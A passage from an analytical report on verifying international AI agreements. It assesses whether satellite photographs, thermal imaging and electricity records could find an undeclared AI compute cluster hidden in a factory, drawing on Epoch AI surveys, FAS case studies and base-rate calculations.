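A large cluster also needs technicians on site. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions scale with the number of chips, 10,000 H100s would have about one every five hours. Even a simple repair, such as unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, requires someone to be there. Technicians are easier to explain in a factory than on the seabed, though any of them could reveal the data center's existence.

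A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten call on-site generation relatively straightforward at any scale and think that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make it look normal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. They conclude that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. The operator would still have to explain the exhaust and fuel supply of gas turbines, or the presence of a reactor.

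Building a data center underground hides it from view but requires a lot of digging. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other excavations. Koopmanschap and Barten write that seismic sensors could pick up the vibration of compressors and fans. But the sensors would have to be close by, so they could be used to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country. Damping the vibration might also prevent detection.

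Most of these traces are ambiguous. A smelter might use too much electricity per tonne because its pots are old, and a factory might add chillers because it has a new product. Baker and colleagues propose that a Verifier faced with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of clusters. At a factory, this would let the owner use production records to explain an innocent mismatch before inspectors arrived.

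### Conversions in the open

Companies have already openly turned industrial sites into AI data centers. The closest match to Patel's example is in Hawesville, Kentucky, where the developer TeraWulf is building a data center on the site of a retired aluminum smelter. In July 2026, TeraWulf announced that Anthropic would lease the data center for 20 years. According to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a filing with the state's utility regulator, the existing transmission lines will serve the new site. The filing estimates that the data center buildings and permanent site infrastructure will cost $3.5 to $4.0 billion, so the grid connection seems to be the main part of the smelter worth keeping.

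Hawesville also shows how many people notice when a smelter stops. Over 600 workers lost their jobs in 2022, and the local utility has since lost about $40 million in transmission revenue. The operators of a secret conversion could preserve the utility's revenue by switching the power straight to the chips, but they would still have to deal with the workers.

The closure itself would arouse little suspicion, at least outside China. AlCircle reports that smelters outside China are closing because they can't get affordable electricity. They depend on long-term contracts at around $40 per MWh, while technology companies are paying more than $115.

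Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, reuses a grid connection that never served a factory. A utility had built one of the country's largest substations there for the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which then abandoned its plan for a giant LCD plant. According to The Information's *5 Ingenious Hacks That Are Boosting AI Data Centers*, Microsoft found the substation unused. SemiAnalysis puts the AI load there at more than 350 MW, with a path to 2 GW or more. The case shows that a planned electronics factory can justify a very large grid connection, but it doesn't show how much power Foxconn would have used. An LCD plant is also a different kind of factory from the assembly campus in the table.

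SpaceXAI went further at Colossus 1 and reused the building itself, the former Electrolux factory in Memphis. It didn't have to build a new shell, but it still had to put the cooling and electrical equipment outside. Epoch AI tracked the cooling equipment at both Colossus and Fairwater from above. These cases show that the conversions are physically feasible, but not how well a determined state would hide one, because the owners didn't try to hide them and Epoch AI knew where to look.

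### Ordinary secrecy

Lawful data center projects can be hard to recognize from public records. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* explains that many American zoning codes have no category for data centers, so developers apply for "light industrial" or "heavy industrial" land. In Coweta County, Georgia, early discussions of Project Sail involved rezoning rural land for light industrial use. The project is now planned to have nine data center buildings with more than four million square feet of floor space. The public at first associated it with Atlas Development, not with Prologis, the large property company developing it. Buyers often use little-known subsidiaries in this way to keep land prices from rising.

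Officials may not be free to share what they know about a site. Kainz (2025) reports in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* that technology companies commonly ask landowners and public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In Mason County, a landowner declined such a request, and five months passed before local officials said publicly that a developer was considering the county for a data center.

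These habits hide who uses a site and what it is for more than they hide that it exists. Substations, transmission upgrades and generator permits still appear in public records, and Tom's Guide advises residents to look for those instead of the words "data center".

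## Tests and surveys with visible-light satellite images

Cooling equipment, generators and substations usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and several groups have tested how much an analyst can learn from the images. Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers is probably the most detailed public one. Its researchers usually read about a data center before looking for it in satellite images, which is much easier than searching a country's factories for one that nobody has mentioned.

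### How Epoch AI finds a data center

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media, commercial databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters, which already included OpenAI's site in Abilene. The researchers find other sites by accident. For example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

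The discovery of data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, followed the usual steps. The New York Times had alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they read that some were in this county. In satellite images of a large part of the county, they noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers. They then compared these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the match confirmed that the buildings were data centers.

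For a cluster inside a working factory, analysts would have no news report to narrow the search to one county and no cleared land to look for. The building would still look like a factory, so comparing it with a company's standard design would not help either.

When the pictures do not turn up a site, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents that mention it, and they often find a more precise address in a permit. Once they have the right building, they look for three kinds of equipment that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

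- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. In some pictures the fans appear as dark holes.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangular boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

The combination matters because each item is common on its own. A factory may already have a substation and cooling towers, so an analyst would have to judge whether it has more of them than its production needs. The equipment may also be indoors. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, with only the cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors and that water-cooled chillers usually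 are. It also says that a building similar in size to a data center, but with only trucks and loading bays around its edges, is probably a warehouse.

How much an analyst can see depends on pixel size. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts need pixels of about 50 centimeters to recognize the equipment, and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. A cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across would be about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimeter image and about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image. Epoch AI also uses aerial photographs and sometimes drone footage. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can close its airspace to aircraft and drones, whereas satellites can pass over without permission.

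### From fans to megawatts

After identifying the cooling equipment, Epoch AI's researchers count the units and estimate how much heat each can remove. They base this on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, using a model that they fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. The site's IT power then follows from a simple formula:

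IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lights.

The Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers provides a check. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for it. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

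144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The two figures differ by less than one percent. Epoch AI assumes a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 for Google, so the overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, and the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW.

Such a close match is not guaranteed, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn. A faster fan moves more air and removes more heat, so two identical cooling towers can have different capacities. Epoch AI now attributes the model's possible factor-of-two error to the "operating point", the conditions under which the equipment runs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of the explanation, which attributed the error to fan speed. A site that the model estimates at 10 MW could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 20 MW. The errors found so far have been smaller, but an agreement that set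 a limit in that range could not rely on fan counts alone.

A satellite photograph can show whether a data center's cooling fans are turning. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade is in a different place in each color and leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports smears on many of the cooling fans in a picture of Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, as well as cars parked at the entrances, and treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. The fan method works only if the picture is sharp and the fans are outdoors.

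Permits, where they exist, help correct the estimate. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power each supplies. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though some of the largest AI data centers now have much less backup than that. Permits also show plans, which may change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

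Epoch AI had six sources on power at Abilene, including company reports and its own models of the cooling equipment and chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For a deliberately hidden site, researchers would have only the estimates from visible equipment and nothing to check them against.

Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it contains, and overhead pictures do not show this. The researchers usually infer the chips from the owner and the date. If Google opened a data center in early 2026, for example, they assume it contains the two generations of TPUs that Google was installing then. This works less well if the owner is unknown. Epoch AI marks both the owner and the user of the chips as "speculative" for a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, although four high-resolution pictures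 of it are available and its operator, VNET, has publicly described its purpose.

A wrong guess about a data center's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than a wrong guess about its fans. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in the Chinese province of Hebei, has 169 MW of IT power. It believes the chips are H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so it counts only 32,000 H100-equivalents. If the same building were full of B200s, at the efficiency of Microsoft's site in Georgia, it would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the cooling equipment would look the same.

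### How much of the world's AI computing the survey covers

The survey has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented 13 large sites, all in the United States. By August 2026 the survey covered 75, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and by late November it covered 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. These average 157 MW, many times the size of a 10 MW cluster, so the survey mostly provides evidence about large sites.

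The first 13 sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered by then, a share that Epoch AI gave as about 15 percent. This was the share that the survey had covered so far. Most of the remainder was in data centers that the researchers had not yet looked at or had left out on purpose. The figure is easy to misread as an estimate of how much computing is hidden, especially under a headline like 404 Media's about hunting for "hidden datacenters", though the article itself reports it correctly. Koopmanschap and Barten also use the 15 percent figure, which is now out of date.

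On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It still leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest ones. It warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them.

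So much computing capacity is unaccounted for that nobody could find a hidden cluster by subtracting the known sites from the total. Even in late 2025, when the total was 15 million H100-equivalents, a cluster of 10,000 would have been less than 0.1% of it, far smaller than the uncertainty in the coverage estimate.

Other surveys also depend on written records. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) draws on 14,939 web pages to list 9,946 data centers of all kinds. It identifies 451 candidates for AI use and finds enough public evidence to confirm 181 of them. It leaves the others unresolved instead of counting them as ordinary data centers, because evidence of AI use may simply not have been published. The same caution applies to a search for hidden clusters, because a successfully hidden cluster would also lack public evidence of AI use.

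*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses images only to confirm sites already on a list. The researchers checked that each address fell on a building that could plausibly be a very large data center, looking for big, uniform buildings, several structures of similar size and visible electrical equipment. This was sometimes difficult even with an address, because some records were out of date or pointed to another building on the same campus, and some new sites were not yet in the available images.

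### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization with long experience tracking nuclear sites by satellite, published two case studies by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's survey. The studies are therefore not an independent test of the survey's method, but they show in detail what an expert can and can't learn from pictures of a known site.

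One study compares satellite images of the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. Khazna accurately announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line later identified as the start of a road. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images better.

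The earliest image, taken in May 2024, is the most interesting for a search. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units five months before the announcement. Nothing about them indicated a data center, and the analyst could interpret them only by knowing the site's later history.

The other study identifies the equipment at Colossus 1 in Memphis, including three substations, rows of gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had labeled two of the substations on a satellite image with capacities of 8 and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's later statements were consistent with this. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate about 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Neither method would separate a cluster's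 power demand from the factory's in a working factory.

Counting the turbines gave a clearer result. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the authorities had allowed 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. The count was useful because it could be compared with the permitted number, which an undeclared site does not have.

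The pictures did not show the chips, the server racks or any indoor cooling equipment, and they did not always show whether a nearby substation served the data center or a neighbor. Foundations can reveal where the racks will go, but only before the roof is on, and a cluster installed in an existing factory would skip that stage. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from them. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but considers rough estimates of capacity valuable.

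The report is otherwise enthusiastic about satellite images, but it warns that identifying even very large data centers may not be feasible without knowing their locations beforehand, because the buildings can be too generic. Smaller ones in existing commercial or industrial buildings may have none of a data center's distinctive features, which is close to the case of a cluster hidden in a factory.

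### Letting software do the looking

An analyst can study a few hundred sites by eye, but searching every factory in a country would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. A government could afford the images. The Federation of American Scientists lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering an area the size of South Korea once would cost at least $1.5 million, and tens of millions at the higher prices. States with their own imaging satellites would not have to buy images.

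*Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), a master's thesis, describes an early attempt at automatic recognition. Buskirk tried two ways of turning the area around a point in an image into numbers. One recorded how sharply the image changes at different distances from the point, and the other recorded repeating patterns in rings around it. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then used the numbers to classify the images. The data came from 79 scenes taken by the American satellite Landsat 8. Buskirk chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on this dataset, which tends to overstate how well a method would work on new images. Landsat's color pixels are also 30 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 m², about what 10,000 H100-equivalents need, would cover little more than two of them.

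Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, produced a newer classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. This result fits their argument about cooling equipment and is the main empirical support for the claim that satellites can reliably find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

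The result is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how the classifier works, how many larger sites it recognized, or how many ordinary buildings it wrongly flagged. If there were only ten larger sites, a program that recognizes three out of four such sites on average would still recognize all ten about one time in eighteen. Four misses don't prove that small sites are invisible either, because a program that recognizes half of them on average would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

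The 10 MW boundary is also uncertain. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and there were no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so its performance could change anywhere in this range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. They take it as evidence that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and add that more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might reveal smaller sites.

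According to the Federation of American Scientists report, automated detection is "primarily conceptual at present". It would need many training images, and the software would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial facilities. Clymer's work shows that it is possible to build a classifier, but recognizing known data centers is a different task from finding one among thousands of factories. Success at the first task does not show how often the software would mistake a smelter or chip plant for a data center.

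### Why most alarms would be false

No owner in these tests and surveys is known to have disguised a data center. Some did not disclose who used theirs, but the cooling equipment and substations were visible to satellites. The detection rates therefore apply to ordinary data centers, and the rate for concealed ones is probably lower. The tests also include only data centers that someone had already found, because researchers must know the right answer to score a result. A data center that nobody had found would not be counted as a miss.

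Even a very good classifier would struggle because hidden clusters, if they exist, are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 100,000 industrial buildings and that five of them contain a hidden cluster. The classifier flags 90 percent of the clusters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. On average it will find

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 clusters

and raise

99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

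Only about one flagged building in 220 would contain a cluster. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Hidden clusters flagged | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Concealment cuts detection to 50% | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| False positives fall to 0.1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
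| A second, independent check with 90% detection and 1% false positives | about 4 | 10 | 29% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 ordinary buildings. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would find only half a cluster more on average and would not reduce the false alarms. The false positive rate at factories is therefore the most important number for a search, but neither the case studies nor the published account of Clymer's test gives it.

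One analyst could look more closely at the pictures behind a thousand alarms in about three months, at half an hour per picture. A thousand challenge inspections would be much harder to manage, both for the inspectors and for the factories that had to admit them, so a search would need to remove most of the false alarms by other means before anyone requested inspections. It could also start with a shorter list. If records of electricity use narrowed the 100,000 buildings to 10,000 without losing any of the five clusters, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000.

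The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make mistakes at different buildings. A chip fab has a large chiller plant and a heavy, steady demand for electricity, so its ordinary operations could look suspicious in both a photograph and the utility's records. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings were also flagged by the second check for such reasons, about 500 false alarms would remain instead of 10.

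## Heat measurements from satellites and aircraft

Wasil and colleagues favor infrared imaging, which is a natural second check on a building that looks suspicious in a photograph. This check is difficult at industrial sites because the outdoor parts of a cluster's cooling system may be only about ten degrees warmer than their surroundings, while many factories contain things hundreds of degrees hotter.

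### What a thermal sensor measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it warms. A thermal sensor records this radiation, and software converts it into the temperature of whatever faces the sky, such as a roof, a parking lot or treetops. This surface temperature is different from air temperature (LCLUC, *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature*, 2026), and it does not measure the total heat a building produces.

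A rough calculation shows how little of a cluster's heat reaches the sensor. Suppose the six air-cooled chillers of a 10 MW cluster cover 200 m² and are 10°C warmer than the roof around them. At everyday temperatures, a square meter radiates about 6 watts more for each extra degree, so the chillers give off an additional

200 m² × 10°C × 6 W per m² per °C = 12 kW

of infrared, or about 0.1 percent of the cluster's heat. Nearly all the rest leaves in warm air, which is almost transparent at the wavelengths that these satellites use. Faster fans would remove more heat without making the chillers look any hotter, so an analyst can't read megawatts off a thermal image.

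The assumed 10°C is realistic. Air leaving this kind of equipment can be 8 to 14°C warmer than the surroundings, according to an Arizona State University study covered in Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds*. The researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around data centers in Mesa and Chandler between June and October 2025.

Cooling towers can be harder to pick out, because in hot, dry weather evaporation can make the air leaving a tower cooler than the air around it. A site cooled with river or sea water releases its heat where the water flows out. Teague and colleagues cite research in which satellite images showed warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant extending up to 100 km, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW.

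The time of day matters because sunlight can heat a roof by far more than 10°C. NASA's training course *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) warns that satellites with a morning pass, such as Landsat, miss the daily and seasonal peaks. Images taken at night, when the sun no longer warms the roofs, would be more useful for finding waste heat. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, passes over at different hours and can provide some night images.

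Clouds block thermal infrared, and bare metal can look much colder than it is because it radiates poorly. *HeatMat* (2026) compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image and found a similar pattern of warm and cool areas but different absolute temperatures. It attributes the difference to the lack of corrections for the atmosphere and surface materials in the Landsat data. Comparing two parts of one image is therefore more reliable than comparing one part with a fixed temperature, as long as the two parts are made of similar materials.

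### Public and commercial satellites

Landsat's thermal images are free, but their pixels are 100 meters wide and each satellite passes over a site only every 16 days. NASA's MODIS instruments observe the whole Earth daily with pixels about a kilometer wide, which researchers can refine to 500 meters by processing the data. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-meter pixels to investors who want to know whether a data center is running.

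The table applies the assumptions above to these pixel sizes, with ten times as many chillers for a 100 MW cluster. For the two coarser sensors, it assumes that all the chillers fall within a single pixel.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Effect of a 10 MW cluster's chillers | Effect of a 100 MW cluster's chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, refined | 500 m | one pixel 0.008°C warmer | one pixel 0.08°C warmer |
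| Landsat | 100 m | one pixel 0.2°C warmer | one pixel 2°C warmer |
| HotSat-2 (commercial) | 3.5 m | about 16 pixels 10°C warmer | about 160 pixels 10°C warmer |

Landsat might detect the larger cluster at night under good conditions, but the smaller one would be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between roofs. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, both could appear as distinct warm patches.

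The best-known commercial example is SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released in January 2026. A bitcoin mine is a fair stand-in for an AI cluster here because both are full of processors that run around the clock. According to SatVu, the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, which the company used to infer which parts of the campus were active and which were dormant (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

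That inference is plausible, because a transformer under load is warmer than an idle one. But neither account gives measured temperatures, a date for the image or any comparison with the mine's own records, so outsiders can't check the inference. SatVu also knew the location of the mine, which is one of the largest in the United States. The company's marketing promises oversight "regardless of weather", which no infrared camera in orbit can provide.

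Searching a country would also take many images, because each one covers 16 km². A single pass over an area the size of South Korea would need more than 6,000. Lagonsin reports that a future constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day, which would help an analyst watch a factory that was already under suspicion.

### Surface temperatures around known data centers

Research on whether data centers warm their neighborhoods gives some idea of what the coarser sensors can detect. The most widely reported result comes from a preprint, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026). It used MODIS data for 2004 to 2024, refined to 500 meters, to study 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. For each site, it compared the surface temperature after the data center opened with the average for the previous five years.

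The rise averaged 2.07°C and ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Marinoni and colleagues also report a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km. If server heat caused this warming, free satellite data could reveal a hidden data center, even kilometers from the site.

Waste heat from the servers almost certainly didn't cause the warming. The study has no comparison group of warehouses or other new buildings, so it can't separate the heat of the servers from the effect of replacing fields with roofs and asphalt. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that about 25,000 m² of roof and pavement, 20°C warmer than grass, would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter pixel by 2°C even without servers. He also calculated that the entire heat output of a 100 MW site, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, comes to about 12.5 watts per square meter, while keeping the ground 1.5°C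 warmer takes at least 15. In practice, most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley assumes that 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C. A 10 MW cluster would cause a tenth of that warming.

Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, makes similar objections for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers. He adds that most of the sites were only around 10 to 20 MW and that operators power them up gradually. Waste heat should therefore increase gradually, but the measured temperature jumps as soon as a site opens. Construction should not cause a sudden jump either, and Masley admits that he can't explain it. Ordinary weather should also have left some of the thousands of sites cooler after opening than before, but the lowest value in the range is a rise of 0.3°C. This suggests a problem in the data or the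 processing.

A peer-reviewed study led by Jiawei Jing used a better design and found almost no server heat. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the study followed 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal satellite images and compared them with control sites. After a data center was built, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler by day because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, the temperature change was negligible directly over the buildings and below 0.3°C across whole clusters of data centers. In drier climates, nighttime warming began during construction, before any servers were running. Jing works for a development company, which may have an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with the energy calculations.

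The critics report hot roofs and Jing reports cool ones, but both can be correct because a new building's effect on the satellite reading depends on its materials and on what stood there before. In both cases, the building affects the reading more than the servers do. A cluster inside an existing factory would not change the roof or the land around it, so an analyst would have only the server heat to look for, which Jing's team could barely detect at large, openly operated data centers.

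### The Memphis turbines

Thermal cameras on aircraft have produced a much clearer result, though for gas turbines rather than chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposes the turbines at Colossus 1, arranged the April 2025 photographs that showed 35 turbines at the site. Mayor Paul Young then said that SpaceXAI, at the time called xAI, had told him it was running only 15. The center arranged another flight, with a thermal camera, through SouthWings, which provides flights for conservation work. The center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. Its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, dates the thermal images to 24 April.

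None of the turbines had a permit at the time. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that the county health department issued the first one in July, for 15 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of 15 allowed turbines seems to reflect this later permit. Whether the company needed a permit in April is disputed. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, county officials maintained that it did not, despite a longstanding federal policy to the contrary. The Memphis Flyer adds that the July permit covers permanent turbines and that the department treated the temporary ones separately.

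The thermal images showed whether turbines were running. Ordinary photographs could show only that they were present, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) cited a satellite image, taken the day before the county granted the permit, with at least 24 turbines still on the site, but gave no count of those running.

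Conditions in Memphis were close to ideal for a thermal camera. The plane could fly near the site, the center already knew where each turbine stood, and gas turbine exhaust is typically around 500°C. A turbine that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity also discards about 20 MW of heat for every 10 MW of power it supplies. A hidden cluster with its own turbines would not appear in the utility's records, but it would be much easier to see in infrared than one on grid power.

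### A cluster among furnaces and kilns

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run and need cooling constantly. This could distinguish a data center from an office, whose heating and cooling follow working hours. The method is less useful at a factory, where many processes also run day and night. The table compares a cluster with common industrial heat sources, using typical engineering values for the industrial temperatures.

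| Source of heat | Temperature | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| AI cluster with air-cooled chillers | exhaust air 8–14°C above the surroundings | nearly constant |
| Chip fab with air-cooled chillers | about the same | nearly constant |
| Aluminum smelter | about 950°C inside the pots, much cooler at the roof vents | nearly constant |
| Cement kiln | 200–350°C on the outer steel shell | constant for weeks or months |
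| Arc-furnace steel mill | about 1,600°C in the molten steel | rises and falls with each batch |

Hot equipment can mask a cluster's heat in a coarse image. A cement kiln shell at 300°C that covers 240 m² of a Landsat pixel would raise the pixel's apparent temperature by about 12°C, while the chillers of a 10 MW cluster would raise it by 0.2°C. If the shell warmed by another 10°C, the pixel's apparent temperature would rise by about 0.6°C more, three times the cluster's effect.

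Smaller pixels would separate the chillers from the kiln if the two stood some distance apart. But Teague and colleagues note that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, a band especially sensitive to very hot objects. At 4.5 micrometers, a surface at 500°C radiates about 700 times as much as one at 27°C. At 11 micrometers, near the band that Landsat uses, the ratio is about 17. A 500°C opening roughly the size of a large floor tile would fill 1 percent of a HotSat-2 pixel, yet it could emit several times as much radiation in the mid-wave band as the rest of the pixel.

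A chip fab, by contrast, has little that would outshine a cluster, but its chillers run at the same temperatures and for the same hours as the cluster's would. A thermal image could confirm that the fab's cooling plant was running, but not show how much of it cooled servers rather than production lines. The thermal check would therefore tend to flag the same innocent fabs that already looked suspicious in visible-light photographs.

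Changes over time are more informative, especially when production stops. If a steel mill closes for a holiday and its furnaces cool, a row of chillers that stays warm for days needs another explanation. If a smelter shut down a potline and ran a cluster instead, the vents above the old pots would cool while new equipment elsewhere warmed up. The analyst would need images from before the change, preferably taken at night in the same season, and would have to compare the equipment with a nearby roof because weather affects the temperature of both. Landsat's images go back decades but are too coarse to show a small cluster, while sharp commercial images exist only for sites that someone chose to photograph.

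Nobody appears to have published a test of thermal imaging on a working factory with a data center inside. Lagonsin lists blast furnaces and cement kilns among the sites that SatVu hopes to monitor. A fair test would give analysts night images of fabs, smelters and steel mills, with data centers at only some of them, and count how many ordinary factories the analysts flagged by mistake. For now, thermal imaging is better suited to checking sites already under suspicion than to finding new ones. Baker and colleagues likewise expect infrared images to help most when inspectors can visit the suspect site.

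## Electricity records, grid measurements and the search for illegal crypto mines

Nearly every factory large enough to hide a cluster has an electricity meter that runs all year, whereas a thermal image covers a few square kilometers at one moment. In hourly meter readings, a cluster that is training a model looks much like a smelter or a chip fab, but in second-by-second readings it can look quite different from both.

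### Load profiles from seconds to seasons

A load profile shows how a site's electricity use varies over time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for days to months, which in hourly data resembles a large, steady industrial load. Serving means answering users' requests with a finished model, so its power use varies with user demand over the day and the week, with irregular bursts.

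The table compares these two profiles with typical patterns for a crypto mine and three kinds of factory.

| Load | Over seconds | Over days | Over seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | regular swings, sometimes by most of the load | flat, with drops when a job stops or fails | slightly higher in hot weather because of cooling |
| AI serving | small, irregular bursts | higher when users are awake | changes with the number of users, and with cooling |
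| Crypto mining | almost flat | flat, though lawful miners often switch off when power is expensive | follows power prices and the price of the coin |
| Chip fab | almost flat | flat day and night | higher in hot or humid weather |
| Aluminum smelter | almost flat | flat day and night | flat, unless power runs short |
| Arc-furnace steel mill | violent, irregular swings during melting | rises and falls with each batch, roughly hourly | stops for maintenance and holidays |

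Electricity readings taken through the day and night can rule out offices and shops, which use much less power at night, but they can't distinguish a training cluster from a smelter, a fab or a crypto mine. A large enough cluster serving users might be detectable inside a smelter, because its power use would rise in the evening while that of the smelting pots would not. Training would not produce a similar pattern in hourly data.

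### Why training makes power swing within seconds

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains the swings using readings from a large training job. Each chip first uses the current model to make predictions on its own small share of the data, then calculates how the model's numbers should change to improve those predictions. The chips then exchange and average these corrections so that every copy of the model stays the same. No chip can start the next round until the exchange is finished.

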